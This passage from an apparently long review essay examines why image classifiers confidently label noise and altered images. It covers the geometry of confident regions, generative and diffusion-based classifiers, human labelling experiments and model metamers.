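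The theorem covers convolutional and residual networks with ReLUs and the usual kinds of pooling, but not vision transformers, whose attention layers aren't piecewise linear. It also doesn't let anyone choose the class, because x determines it. Its biggest limitation is that α can be arbitrarily large, while pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, the theorem doesn't directly apply to images.

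They therefore tested real networks by multiplying uniform random noise by the smallest factor that gave 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 network. When they clipped the results back to the valid range, 99.9% of them still got more than 95% confidence, so limiting pixel values does little to prevent high confidence. But if the noise runs from 0 to 1, multiplying it by 8.1 and clipping it sets almost nine tenths of the values to the maximum, so these pictures are mostly white, unlike ordinary static.

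### What ordinary training leaves open

The loss in ordinary training is an average over the training photographs and has no term for any other image. Outside the photographs, the labels depend on whatever the architecture and the trained weights happen to produce. Bayes' rule shows what is missing:

p(class | image) = p(image | class) × p(class) / p(image)

Nearly every network discussed so far is a discriminative classifier, which learns the left-hand side directly. It never has to learn p(image), the probability of the image itself. Nguyen and colleagues offered this as their main explanation of fooling images. A classifier that only has to separate its classes can assign each of them a much larger region of image space than the photographs of that class occupy.

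Hein and colleagues' attempts to fix the problem support this explanation. They added blurred noise to the training data and trained the network to give every class the same probability on it. In a second version, they also searched during training for the changes to each noise image, up to 0.3 per pixel value, that most raised the network's confidence. The table gives the average confidence of CIFAR-10 networks in their top class, which can't be lower than 10%.

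| Training | CIFAR-10 test photographs | ImageNet photographs of other things | Blurred noise | Noise after a search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 75.7% | 82.5% | 100.0% |
| With noise | 94.6% | 74.9% | 10.0% | 98.5% |
| With searched noise | 94.8% | 74.4% | 10.0% | 11.2% |

Training on noise removed the network's confidence on noise, but a search could find noise that restored almost all of it. A network trained on noise found by such a search resisted the same kind of search and made no more errors on ordinary photographs. Both kinds of training reduced confidence on some photographs of things outside the ten classes, but not on others. Average confidence on photographs of house numbers fell from 80.0% to 32.7% with noise and 26.3% with searched noise, but it hardly changed on the ImageNet photographs.

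The theorem still applies to the retrained networks. For the best one on CIFAR-10, the median factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead changes the architecture, adding an extra class that dominates the original ones as an input moves far from the data. This removes the guarantee of extreme confidence at great distances, but searches on images never reach those distances.

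### Sampling a confident region

Salvatore and colleagues set out to measure confident regions inside the valid range. For a class c and images with D pixel values, they define the region as

{x in [0, 1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > 0.9}

They call it the network's perceptual manifold. To sample from it, they start from uniform random noise and run an unbounded targeted search until the target class's probability passes 0.9. They repeat this up to a million times per region and estimate the dimension of the resulting set of images in two ways.

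The participation ratio describes how evenly the images vary in different directions. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the set's main axes, then

participation ratio = (Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

Two equal variances give 2. Variances of 10, 1 and 1 give 144/102, or about 1.4, because nearly all of the variation is along one axis. The maximum is D, which is reached when all the variances are equal.

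The other measure compares each image's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to the second nearest. In d dimensions, the ratio of the second distance to the first exceeds m with probability m⁻ᵈ, so the median ratio is 1.41 when d is 2 and 1.035 when d is 20. The estimate of d is too low unless the number of samples grows exponentially with d, so Salvatore and colleagues treat large estimates as lower bounds.

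The first network was a standard WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with 94.78% accuracy on ordinary photographs and 0% robust accuracy. Its confident regions had a participation ratio of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, and the neighbour method gave at least 500. For real photographs of each class, the same two methods gave about 10 and 20, respectively. The table compares participation ratios across networks.

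| Network | Pixel values | Confident region | Photographs of the class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | About 3,060 | About 10 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | About 250 | About 10 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat", small images | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a bedroom" | 150,528 | Over 135,000 | About 20 |
| Standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 150,528 | Over 130,000 | About 20 |

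CLIP has no fixed classes, so its region consists of all images whose similarity to a caption is at least 0.6. This is a high threshold, since photographs typically score about 0.3 against a simple caption and white noise about 0.25. As a control, Salvatore and colleagues used the nonsense caption "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg". Its region had about the same dimension as the regions for meaningful captions, and samples from both kinds of region looked like noise. The large dimension therefore does not depend on what CLIP has learned about bedrooms.

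They infer from these numbers that standard networks are "exponentially misaligned" with people. Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so the network would classify exponentially more images as cats than people would. They also propose that this misalignment causes adversarial examples. If the cat region nearly fills image space, every photograph of a dog is close to it.

### From dimension to distance

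A simple model shows why the dimension of a region would matter for distance. Salvatore and colleagues replaced the region with a filled ellipsoid of dimension d at a random position in the D-dimensional cube. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term counts the directions in which the ellipsoid has no width. In each of them, the ellipsoid and the image have independent random positions between 0 and 1, and the average squared difference between two such numbers is 1/6.

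With D = 3,072 and d = 20, which is close to the dimension of the photographs, the first term is 3,052/6, or about 509. This is almost the same as the average squared distance between two random images, 512. With d = 3,060, the first term is 12/6 = 2, which is an L2 length of 1.4. An attack with the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 can change an image by an L2 length of up to 1.7.

The second term matters at high dimensions because an ellipsoid can extend in every direction and still be too narrow to reach most of the cube. In simulations with radii between 6 and 30, the squared distance was still about 50 when d was 3,072. That is a distance of about 7, well beyond the usual attack budget, so high dimension alone doesn't produce adversarial examples in the model. Standard networks are easier to fool than the model suggests, because searches from noise reached the class after a squared distance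 close to zero.

### How much of the dimension comes from the noise

That short distance creates a problem for measuring dimension. Uniform noise already varies equally in all 3,072 directions, with an average squared distance of 256 from mid-grey. If a search moves each noise image by a squared distance of only a few units, the resulting images will vary in almost the same way as the noise.

A finite sample makes equal variances look slightly unequal, so N samples of pure noise in D dimensions have a participation ratio of about D / (1 + D/N). For CIFAR-10 and a million samples, that is 3,072/1.003, or about 3,063. The standard network's regions scored about 3,060. For ImageNet images, the formula gives roughly 131,000, and the standard ResNet-50's regions scored just over 130,000. We would expect similar scores from images that had hardly changed, so we can infer very little about the shape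 of the region from these figures.

The word "dimension" is also ambiguous here. The network's output changes continuously, so an image with a probability of 0.95 can change slightly in any direction without its probability falling below 0.9. Strictly, every non-empty confident region therefore has the full 3,072 dimensions, whether or not the network is robust. Photographs are only part of what people would recognise as a cat, since they would also accept many grainy or oddly coloured pictures. Some of the gap between 10 and 3,060 thus comes from comparing photographs with everything a search can find.

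These problems don't affect the distances themselves. The distance a search finds is an upper bound on the true distance to the region, so if it is close to zero, the true distance must be too. On a standard network, almost any image of static is very close to an image that the network confidently classifies as "cat". Salvatore and colleagues also started from photographs of other classes, with "truck" as the target, and found slightly shorter distances than from noise. A region this close to nearly every image must be spread throughout image space, but it may fill little of that space, just as every house in a city can be close to a road while roads cover little of the ground.

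The searches on robust networks also started from noise with all 3,072 dimensions, so a final value as low as 250 means they removed most of the noise's variety. That value may still reflect where the searches tend to end rather than the whole region, because a gradient search doesn't sample a region evenly.

### Eighteen networks of different robustness

To test their explanation, Salvatore and colleagues measured 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies between 0% and just over 70%. The more robust networks had regions of lower dimension, and the average squared distance from noise rose with robustness, from nearly zero to about 600. The researchers found the same trends on ImageNet, using nine classes and a threshold of 0.8.

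Their explanation predicts this, but a correlation across trained networks can't establish that the dimension causes the vulnerability. Nearly all the robust networks had adversarial training or a close variant, which changes a classifier's gradients and features in many ways. Such training could lower the dimension and raise the robustness without one causing the other. The link with distance also holds partly by definition, since a network is robust only if the regions of the wrong classes stay some distance from its test photographs.

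The fixed threshold is another difficulty. Standard networks often give correctly classified photographs at least 95% confidence, but robust ones give them only 60% to 70%, so a threshold of 0.9 selects much more extreme images on a robust network. Halving all of a network's scores would leave its labels, boundaries and robust accuracy unchanged. With two classes, however, an image would then need an original lead of 4.4 instead of 2.2 to reach 0.9, and the region would shrink. Salvatore and colleagues also sometimes had to add noise or momentum to the search, mostly on the more robust networks, and this could affect which images it found.

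Comparing classes within one network avoids most of these problems, because the training, the threshold and usually the search are the same. Salvatore and colleagues inspected the samples themselves and found recognisable ones only in the lowest-dimensional regions of the most robust networks. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the samples for horse, dog and deer were recognisable, and their regions had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. In a network with 60.04% robust accuracy, recognisable samples for dog and horse came from regions with ratios of 307 and 289. A network with 43.21% robust accuracy gave only unrecognisable samples, and its lowest ratio was 1,397.

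Even this comparison is somewhat circular. Recognisable pictures have large, smooth shapes in which neighbouring pixels vary together, and this automatically lowers the participation ratio. The low dimension and the recognisable pictures may therefore reflect the same change in the samples. Low dimension alone also doesn't ensure a match with people. On the most robust networks, the main directions in which the samples varied matched those of real photographs only slightly better than chance.

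An intervention would be much better evidence than data from more networks. Researchers could train a network to have smaller confident regions without showing it any attacked images, then check whether its robust accuracy rises with its average confidence on photographs held constant.

### Random slices through image space

An earlier method largely avoids the problem with noise. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) started from a training photograph of another class and restricted the search to d randomly chosen directions. They found the smallest d at which the search could typically raise the target's probability to 50%.

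In three-dimensional space, a line and a plane nearly always meet because their dimensions add up to three, but two lines usually miss each other. By the same reasoning, if a random d-dimensional slice of a D-dimensional image space reliably meets the class's region, that region should have a dimension of about D − d. For regions that aren't flat, this estimate measures how many directions they cover as seen from the starting point, so a small, distant blob counts as low-dimensional even though it has some width in every direction.

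For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the estimated dimension of every class's region was above 3,000, out of 3,072 for the whole image space. A few dozen random directions were therefore enough to reach any class from a photograph of something else. This estimate doesn't depend on variation left over from the starting noise, and it supports the view that each class's region extends through most of image space. However, the search as defined doesn't keep pixel values between 0 and 1, so some of its endpoints may lie outside the valid range, where high confidence is easier to reach.

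Across the many networks in the same study, those with higher-dimensional class regions tended to be more accurate on noisy, blurred and otherwise corrupted photographs, so a high dimension is not necessarily a defect. The dimension also rose with more training data and wider layers, and fell when the researchers trained a network on randomly shuffled labels. Averaging several networks, however, improved performance while lowering the dimension.

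These findings suggest the opposite of the 2026 findings, though two of the researchers worked on both studies. The results don't strictly contradict each other, since the studies concern different kinds of robustness and use different thresholds and methods. A network that generalises well may need to accept a wide variety of images for each class, and we can't tell from the dimension of the region alone whether the network is accepting this useful variety or static.

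### How many regions surround an image

In *Multi-attacks*, Fort (2023) asked how finely a network divides the space around an image. He looked for a single change that, when added to many images, would make the network give each one its own randomly assigned label. On an ImageNet ResNet-50 with 224 by 224 pixel images, this worked for every image in batches of up to about 160. It worked equally well when the starting images were random noise instead of photographs.

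To estimate the number of regions from this, Fort imagined a random change that takes each image into a confident region of some class. With C classes, the chance that all n images land in their assigned class is 1/Cⁿ, so each image would have to have about Cⁿ regions around it for one such change to exist. With 1,000 classes and 100 images, that is 10³⁰⁰ regions, though Fort gives the estimate only as 10 to a power on the order of 100.

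The calculation assumes that the change is found by chance, but the search follows gradients. If the gradients differ enough between images, one could compute a small change for each image and add them together, and each would mainly affect its own image. This could work even with a modest number of regions around each image, so the estimate reflects the toy model's assumptions more than any measurement. The changes were also fairly large compared with the usual limit of 8/255.

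His pictures of flat slices are better evidence that the boundaries are intricate. Starting from a photograph of a biplane, he optimised two directions so that, in the slice they define, the regions the network labelled "laptop" spelled "AGI" and those it labelled "turtle" formed a picture of a tortoise, against a background labelled "daisy". A linear classifier would give each class a single convex area in any slice, so these shapes could not appear. But he searched for this slice among an enormous number, and a typical one may be much simpler.

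### Are generative classifiers harder to fool?

A generative classifier learns what the images of each class look like, or p(image | class), and uses Bayes' rule to choose a class. Nguyen and colleagues predicted that a model that also estimated p(image) would be harder to fool, because it could give a fooling image a low p(image) and lower its confidence. In 2014 no generative model was good enough on ImageNet to test this.

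Bayes' rule alone doesn't provide this protection. Suppose a model gives an image of static a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰ as an ostrich and 10⁻⁵⁰¹⁰ as a crane, with the other classes lower still. The ratio between the first two is ten billion to one, so the classifier assigns nearly all its probability to ostrich. To avoid this, the model also has to lower its confidence when the image itself is improbable.

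Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, built this into a classifier for handwritten digits. They trained a separate generative model for each digit. To classify an image, each model searches for the closest picture it can produce, and the digit's score ℓ depends mainly on how close that picture is. The probability of digit y is then

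p(y | x) = (exp(aℓ_y) + η) / Σ_c (exp(aℓ_c) + η)

where a is a scaling factor and η a small constant. If no model can produce anything like the image, η is much larger than the exponential terms and every digit gets about 10%.

They tested the generative classifier with what they call distal adversarials, which are images far from the training data, usually resembling noise, that a model still classifies confidently. They started from random noise and tried to raise the probability of a chosen digit to at least 0.9. The search produced unrecognisable images that reached this threshold on a standard network and on Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained digit network, but none on the generative classifier.

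The search on Mądry and colleagues' network did not produce a recognisable digit, although searches on adversarially trained networks for photographs often produce recognisable pictures. Schott and colleagues point out that pixels in this dataset are almost entirely black or white, so rounding each one gives much of the same robustness. A network can resist small changes in this way without learning much about what a "1" looks like.

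The generative classifier succeeds partly by design, because η lowers its confidence on images that none of its models fit well. But adding the same constant to ordinary networks didn't help with unrecognisable images, so the generative models must also help. The test was strict, too. Schott and colleagues set η so that real test digits had a median confidence of 0.9, which meant a fooling image had to score as well as a typical real digit. But the classifier's internal search makes its gradients hard to compute, and that alone can make a gradient search fail. The method classified 99% of ordinary digits correctly but only 54% of CIFAR-10 photographs.

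In *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019), Grathwohl and colleagues ran a similar test on photographs. They trained a network to model CIFAR-10 images as well as their labels, and compared it with a standard classifier and an adversarially trained one. For each network, they started from noise and changed it until the network gave "car" a probability above 0.9. They judged by eye that the standard classifier's images were unstructured noise, the adversarially trained one's had some structure, and their own network's had visible features of cars. This supports the prediction, though only for one class and a handful of pictures. Their network did much worse against small adversarial changes to photographs, with a robust accuracy of only 8.20% in a later test that allowed changes of up to 8/255.

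The prediction also assumes that the model estimates p(image) sensibly, and often it doesn't. Grathwohl and colleagues tested Glow, a generative model trained on CIFAR-10, on photographs of house numbers. Given one picture of each kind, Glow assigned a higher probability to the CIFAR-10 picture only about 5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Lowering the confidence on images with low probability under Glow would therefore have penalised the CIFAR-10 pictures more than the house numbers.

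Diffusion models made generative classifiers much more accurate under attack. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023) describes a classifier that adds noise to an image and has a diffusion model predict that noise given each possible class label. The classifier chooses the class with the smallest average prediction error. On 512 CIFAR-10 test images, its accuracy was 93.55% without an attack and 35.94% when an attack could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. Three earlier generative classifiers scored between 0% and 8.20% under attack.

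Robust accuracy rose to 75.67% when the researchers first adjusted each input slightly, by up to 8/255 per value, to make it more probable under the diffusion model. The diffusion classifier had never trained on attacked images, yet it beat the best adversarially trained network in the comparison, which reached 70.90%. An ideal version of the classifier reached 100%, but it had also learned the test images, so it only needed to match each altered image to the nearly identical original. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) followed with a theoretical analysis of what such a classifier can guarantee.

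Generative classifiers also seem to rely on more human-like features. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) tested them on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. People classify these pictures by shape 96% of the time on average, while most discriminative networks tend to classify them by texture. Classifiers made from the image generators Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Parti chose the shape 99%, 93% and 92% of the time. Such classifiers should be harder to fool with the repeated textures that worked on AlexNet.

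These experiments with diffusion models all used pictures of real objects, so none tested whether a search from noise would end in a fooling image. The diffusion classifier turns its errors into probabilities with an ordinary softmax and has no equivalent of η. It could therefore give static a probability near 1 of being an ostrich just because the errors for the other classes are slightly higher.

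## Can people tell which class an image was made for?

Most judgements of recognisability so far came from researchers who knew the target class. Several groups have instead asked people who didn't know it to label the finished images. Their results range from 74% agreement with the network down to chance, largely because the groups used different images and offered different labels.

### Guessing what the network reported

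Zhou and Firestone told participants that a machine had given some pictures surprising labels, and asked them to guess those labels. They ran eight experiments online, seven with 200 people each and one with 400. Four used the patterns that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved, and one used static made by the same researchers. The other three used pictures of real things, altered to mislead a network: handwritten digits with some changed pixels, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer models of objects with a misleading surface texture.

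Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many participants did better than chance. Dujmović and colleagues later calculated the average agreement from the same data.

| Images | Choice | Average agreement | Chance | Participants above chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evolved patterns | Network's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% | 98% |
| Evolved patterns | Network's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% | 91% |
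| Evolved patterns | 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% | 88% |
| Evolved patterns, asking "What is this?" | 48 labels | 10.0% | 2.1% | 90% |
| Evolved static | Eight pictures for one label | 29.0% | 12.5% | 81% |
| Altered digits | The nine other digits | 16.0% | 11.1% | 89% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch | Two labels | 73.5% | 50% | 87% |
| Objects with a misleading texture | Two labels | 59.6% | 50% | 83% |

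The last column is high even where the average is only slightly above chance. Each participant saw 100 altered digits, and on that many, someone who is right 16% of the time will beat the 11.1% chance level about nine times out of ten. So a slight advantage shared by everyone is enough to produce the 89%. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that 45% of blindfolded participants would count as agreeing with the network in the 48-label test. None of the 335 people who took that test matched the network on even half of the pictures.

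The most surprising result is that participants matched each of eight static pictures to its class more often than chance. They saw all eight pictures at once, with a label and five photographs of that class, and picked the static that matched best. Zhou and Firestone point out that a small object is often visible near the middle of the static on very close inspection. Accuracy also rose over the eight trials, which they attribute to practice. But all eight pictures stayed on the screen, so participants may also have ruled out the ones they had already used.

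### Narrowing down the labels

For the same 48 patterns, people chose the right label 74% of the time when given two labels and 10% of the time when given 48. Suppose they recognised some patterns outright and guessed at random on the rest. The two-label result would then imply that they recognised 48% of the patterns, and the 48-label result only 8%. These estimates are too far apart for that to be how people chose, so the explanation can't be right.

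A better explanation is that people use colours and shapes to rule out some of the labels. Dujmović and colleagues found that agreement in the 48-label test was at or below chance for 21 of the patterns. Suppose people guess blindly on those 21 and narrow the list to six labels, including the network's, on each of the other 27. They would then agree with the network 10.3% of the time with 48 labels and 75% of the time with two, very close to the real figures. This model is crude, since people readily identified a few patterns, such as the chain-link fence, and did slightly better than chance on nearly all the patterns when given two labels. But it shows that people could reach 74% agreement while recognising hardly any of the patterns outright.

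Zhou and Firestone doubted that their participants recognised most of the images. They compared the images to a cloud that looks like a dog without appearing to be one. In their view, the network is in much the same position as the participants, because it also has to pick the best label from a fixed list and can't answer that a picture merely resembles a bagel.

This is a fair point about the label, but it doesn't explain the network's confidence. When Dujmović and colleagues offered people alternative labels that shared a picture's obvious features, agreement with the network's label fell almost to chance. The network gave that label more than 99% confidence on the same ten pictures, even though all of the alternatives were among its 1,000 classes.

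Zhou and Firestone tried to rule out superficial matching by offering the network's second-ranked label as the alternative, such as "pretzel" for a golden blob labelled "bagel". People still preferred the top-ranked label, though agreement fell to 61.6%. Dujmović and colleagues object that when the top label gets over 99% confidence, the second gets very little, and there is no particular reason why people should find it the most tempting alternative.

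### Changing the pictures as well as the labels

Nguyen and colleagues had evolved five patterns for each class, and Zhou and Firestone used one of the five. For ten classes, Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which of the five looked most and least like the class. They then showed the best patterns to one new group of 100 people and the worst to another, with four labels to choose from for each pattern. People chose the network's label far more often than the 25% expected by chance for the best patterns and clearly less often than that for the worst, although the network was equally confident about both.

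Low agreement is expected for pictures chosen because they look unlike their class. The useful finding is that a network's confidence doesn't indicate whether people can match a pattern to "penguin". One recognisable penguin is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned what penguins look like to us.

People also labeled patterns and static evolved to fool a digit classifier. Choosing from ten labels, they agreed with the network about 26% of the time on pictures made for ImageNet networks, but hardly more than the 10% expected by chance on those made for the digit classifier. On the digit static, their agreement was exactly at chance.

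In another experiment, the researchers started from random noise and used an ordinary gradient search to change it until a standard AlexNet or ResNet-18 was more than 99% confident in the target class. In each trial, 200 participants saw three of the finished pictures and five photographs of the target class, and were asked which picture contained the object. For both networks, participants chose the picture made for that class at the chance rate of one in three, and no single picture was matched to its class significantly more often than chance.

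A three-way choice with example photographs is an easy test, and people can do well on it without recognising anything in the image. Failing it is therefore much stronger evidence that they can't recognise the class than passing it is that they can. The search's changes to the noise made AlexNet assign it to the target class but gave people no usable hint of that class. The evolved static did give people some hint, so results for one kind of static don't necessarily apply to another.

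### Images that fool ten networks

In their "knowable noise" conjecture, Zhou and Firestone proposed that people will tend to see a resemblance to the target class when the altered parts of an image are visible, the image also fools other networks, and the attacked network is about as accurate as people.

Dujmović and colleagues ran a similar test. From 10,000 evolved patterns, they selected 20 that at least nine of ten ImageNet networks labeled the same way, with a median confidence of about 93%. They first asked 20 people to write three labels of their own for each pattern, then used those labels to choose three wrong answers from the ImageNet classes. A second version of the test used random wrong answers.

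When the alternatives were random classes, people chose the networks' label much more often than chance. When the alternatives were based on what people had written, they chose the label slightly less than 25% of the time. These results are consistent with the conjecture if "resemble" means looking more like the target than like a random other class, but not if it means looking more like the target than like anything else.

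Taking the alternatives from free naming, as this design does, can make a forced choice stricter. It tests whether people choose the target over the names people gave the picture unprompted, whereas random alternatives test only whether the picture has anything in common with its target. The selection of patterns makes the result look somewhat worse for the networks, because one of the researchers had removed any pattern that simply depicted its class. Even so, participants agreed with each other more than with the networks, so they evidently saw similar things in the patterns, but not the classes the networks assigned.

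### Asking people to settle a disagreement

In these experiments, people had to choose one of the labels even if they recognized nothing in the image. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, let participants reject every class. They started from random noise and searched for images that two networks would label differently, then asked people what the images showed. At least one network had to be wrong, and often both were.

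Suppose network A should see a 7 and network B a 3. The search tries to maximise

min{ p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7) }

where p_A(7) is the probability A gives to a 7 being present. If A gives 0.95 to 7 and 0.02 to 3, while B gives 0.90 to 3 and 0.10 to 7, the four terms are 0.95, 0.98, 0.90 and 0.90, so the score is 0.90. If B also sees a 7, the score drops to nearly zero. The researchers kept only images that scored at least 0.75. They also gave every network a separate probability for each class instead of a softmax, so the networks could report no digit too.

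Thirty people rated how likely it was that each of the ten digits was present in 720 of these images and 100 ordinary handwritten digits, using a five-point scale from 0% to 100%. They could give a high rating to several digits or none. Golan and colleagues then measured how strongly each of nine networks' probabilities correlated with each person's ratings.

Schott and colleagues' generative digit classifier best predicted what people saw. When the search looked for images that this network and an ordinary classifier would label differently, the result was almost always a recognisable digit, and people saw the digit that the generative network assigned. When the search used two ordinary classifiers, people saw no digit in the resulting images. One of the ordinary classifiers had also been trained on pictures that weren't digits, but it still classified meaningless images as digits.

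These results strengthen the earlier evidence for the generative classifier. Schott and colleagues found no images that fooled it, which could have meant that their search was too weak. Golan and colleagues did find images that it labelled confidently, and these mostly looked like the digits it labelled them as.

A second experiment used 60 people and seven networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. The best predictor overall was Grathwohl and colleagues' network, which models images as well as their labels, followed by two adversarially trained networks. These three did not differ significantly on the controversial images alone. Grathwohl and colleagues' network led overall because it made better predictions on ordinary photographs. A much simpler generative method, which compares pixels directly with those of the training images, had come second on digits but came last on photographs.

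The case for generative classifiers is therefore strong for digits, but for photographs it is no stronger than the case for adversarial training. None of the networks in either experiment predicted a person's ratings as well as the average of the other participants did. The generative digit classifier predicted people's ratings of ordinary digits worse than the ordinary classifiers did, so the ranking depends on which images are tested.

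### Matching a network's activity instead of its label

Every search so far in this section stops when the network assigns the image to the right class, a condition that many different images can meet. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) used a more demanding goal. The researchers started from faint random noise on a grey background and changed it until the activity at one stage of a network matched the activity that a real photograph produced there. They call the resulting images model metamers, after metamers in colour vision, which are physically different lights that look the same.

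If A is the list of numbers that the photograph produces at the chosen stage and A′ is the list for the changed noise, the search minimises

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

For example, suppose a stage has only two numbers, one for feathers and one for a long neck, and the "ostrich" score is their sum. A photograph produces 3 and 2, for a score of 5. A search for an image that gets the "ostrich" label could end at 9 and 0, which is a higher score with no long neck, while a metamer of the photograph has to produce 3 and 2.

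A network computes each stage from the one before, so a metamer that nearly matches a photograph at one stage also nearly matches it at all the later ones, including the scores for every class. The search therefore hasn't pushed the network into an extreme state that no photograph would cause, as it may have with fooling images. If people can't recognise the metamer, the network must have discarded information they need, or combined it differently from the way people do.

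Feather and colleagues made metamers from 400 photographs in 16 everyday categories, such as dogs, boats and chairs. Participants saw each image for 0.3 seconds, followed by a burst of noise, and then clicked one of 16 icons. People recognised about 89% of real photographs in a laboratory version of the task, and at least as many online, so the short viewing time wasn't much of an obstacle.

The metamers made for the early stages of a network closely resembled the original photographs, and people recognised them. People recognised fewer of those made for later stages, and at the last stages of ten standard networks their accuracy was close to chance (about 6%), while the networks recognised the metamers as well as they did the photographs. People's mistakes on the metamers had no reliable pattern, whereas their answers to the evolved patterns followed colour and shape.

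Five of these networks had trained on much larger datasets than ImageNet. Networks that learned without labels gave similar results, as did networks trained on photographs restyled to encourage the use of shape rather than texture. The mismatch therefore isn't simply a result of learning from labels or relying on texture.

A recognisable metamer is weaker evidence than an unrecognisable one. As Feather and colleagues note, a network that passed its input on unchanged would do perfectly on this test without being able to recognise anything. Early stages are close to this case, because they discard so little that matching them nearly reconstructs the photograph. Recognition at the late stages is more informative, because the network has discarded most of the irrelevant detail by then.

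### What adversarial training changes

Engstrom and colleagues altered one photograph to match the activity another produced in a network's late layers, and judged by eye that the results looked much better on robust networks. Feather and colleagues confirmed this with human participants, who found metamers from all five adversarially trained networks in the main experiments significantly more recognisable than those from standard networks. Training on random changes of the same size didn't make metamers more recognisable, so the benefit doesn't come simply from exposure to noisy pictures.

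Even so, people recognised the late-stage metamers less often than real photographs for every network. The researchers add that having people choose from 16 icons makes recognition look better than it is, because they can sometimes pick the right category even for a severely distorted image.

Feather and colleagues normally avoid image priors, because a prior could hide the difference between the network and people. When they added a preference for smooth images to the search on a standard AlexNet, its metamers became more recognisable, but were still less recognisable than those from an adversarially trained AlexNet. This supports the view that adversarial training changes what the network has learned, and doesn't just stop the search from using fine speckle.

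More robustness didn't reliably make metamers more recognisable. Across 26 networks, robustness correlated with the recognisability of final-stage metamers at 0.73, but mostly because the adversarially trained networks were higher on both. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust. The version that smoothed its internal signals before reducing their resolution had much more recognisable metamers, mainly at the middle stages. These results, like the failed multi-resolution defence, are a reason not to measure robustness by how recognisable a network's pictures are.

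### Can other networks stand in for people?

Feather and colleagues found a possible faster alternative to human experiments. They showed each network's metamers to all the other networks, and the average recognition by those networks closely tracked recognition by people. Other networks generally failed to recognise late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet50, but did better with those from adversarially trained networks. The researchers conclude that much of the mismatch with people comes from quirks of individual networks.

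The patterns that fooled at least nine of ten networks may not contradict this, because Dujmović and colleagues selected them for the networks' agreement. Agreement between networks may predict human recognition well across unselected images and still fail on images chosen or optimised for that agreement. A set of networks is therefore a sensible first filter, but a poor substitute for people when the search itself uses several networks.

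This limits what one can conclude from *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025). The researchers extended the method to newer networks, including vision transformers, and matched the activity of three or four networks at once by switching between them every few steps. Other networks gave the late-stage metamers the right label about 42% of the time on average, compared with under 20% in most of the researchers' earlier experiments. The researchers inspected the metamers themselves and found those from groups of convolutional networks recognisable, but those from groups of standard transformers neither recognisable nor natural-looking.

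The researchers conclude that convolutional networks are closer to human vision, but they used networks rather than people to score recognisability. People might have scored the images differently. For example, the metamers from adversarially trained transformers looked remarkably natural to the researchers, yet other networks often mislabelled them. The researchers suggest that these images lack fine details that networks need but people might not. Giving people a 16-icon test like the one Feather and colleagues used would settle whether they can recognise the images.

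### Differences that people miss

An unrecognisable metamer shows a difference that people can see but the network doesn't detect. In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) looked for the opposite, changes that affect the network's response but that people miss. They started from a photograph and gradually changed it along directions defined by the texture-like features of an adversarially trained ResNet50. Participants saw the original and the changed picture for 0.2 seconds each, then a third picture, and said which of the first two it matched. Their answers determined the size of the next change.

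People were less sensitive to changes in the network's early features than in its late ones. Kamao and colleagues infer that the network matches human vision less well at its early stages. This seems to be the opposite of what Feather and colleagues found, but the two studies measure different things. An early stage can preserve everything people need to recognise a dog and also respond to fine differences that nobody can see, so its metamers will be recognisable even though it is more sensitive than people are. People can also tell two pictures apart without naming either, so Kamao and colleagues' experiment measures how finely people and the network distinguish images near a photograph. It can't show where either would draw the boundary between a dog and a cat.

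## Can the search change what people see?

Researchers can study where people draw the boundary between a dog and a cat by changing a photograph of a dog until a network labels it "cat", then asking people what it shows. Gaziv and colleagues found that small changes computed with an adversarially trained network can stop people from answering "dog", but small changes computed with a standard network do not. Many researchers had assumed that people would keep answering "dog" after any small change.

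### Turning dogs into crabs

They used four versions of ResNet50, one standard and three adversarially trained with L2 perturbation limits of 1, 3 and 10. The photographs came from nine classes: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. The researchers made nine altered versions of each photograph, one that only had to move the network away from the correct class and eight that each targeted a different one of the remaining classes.

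The main experiments allowed an L2 change of up to 30, while two typical photographs are about 130 apart. A limit of 30 is large for an attack. Gaziv and colleagues note on a web page about the work that limits of 3 or less are typical. But random changes of this size raised people's error rate only from 11.6% to 13.4%, according to the supplement to *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*.

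The 119 online participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then clicked one of nine labelled buttons, with no time limit. People sometimes click at random when their attention lapses, so the researchers mixed in circles and triangles that everyone should get right. If someone guesses on a share γ of the trials, the rate p′ at which they pick a given class is

p′ = (1 − γ)p + γ/9

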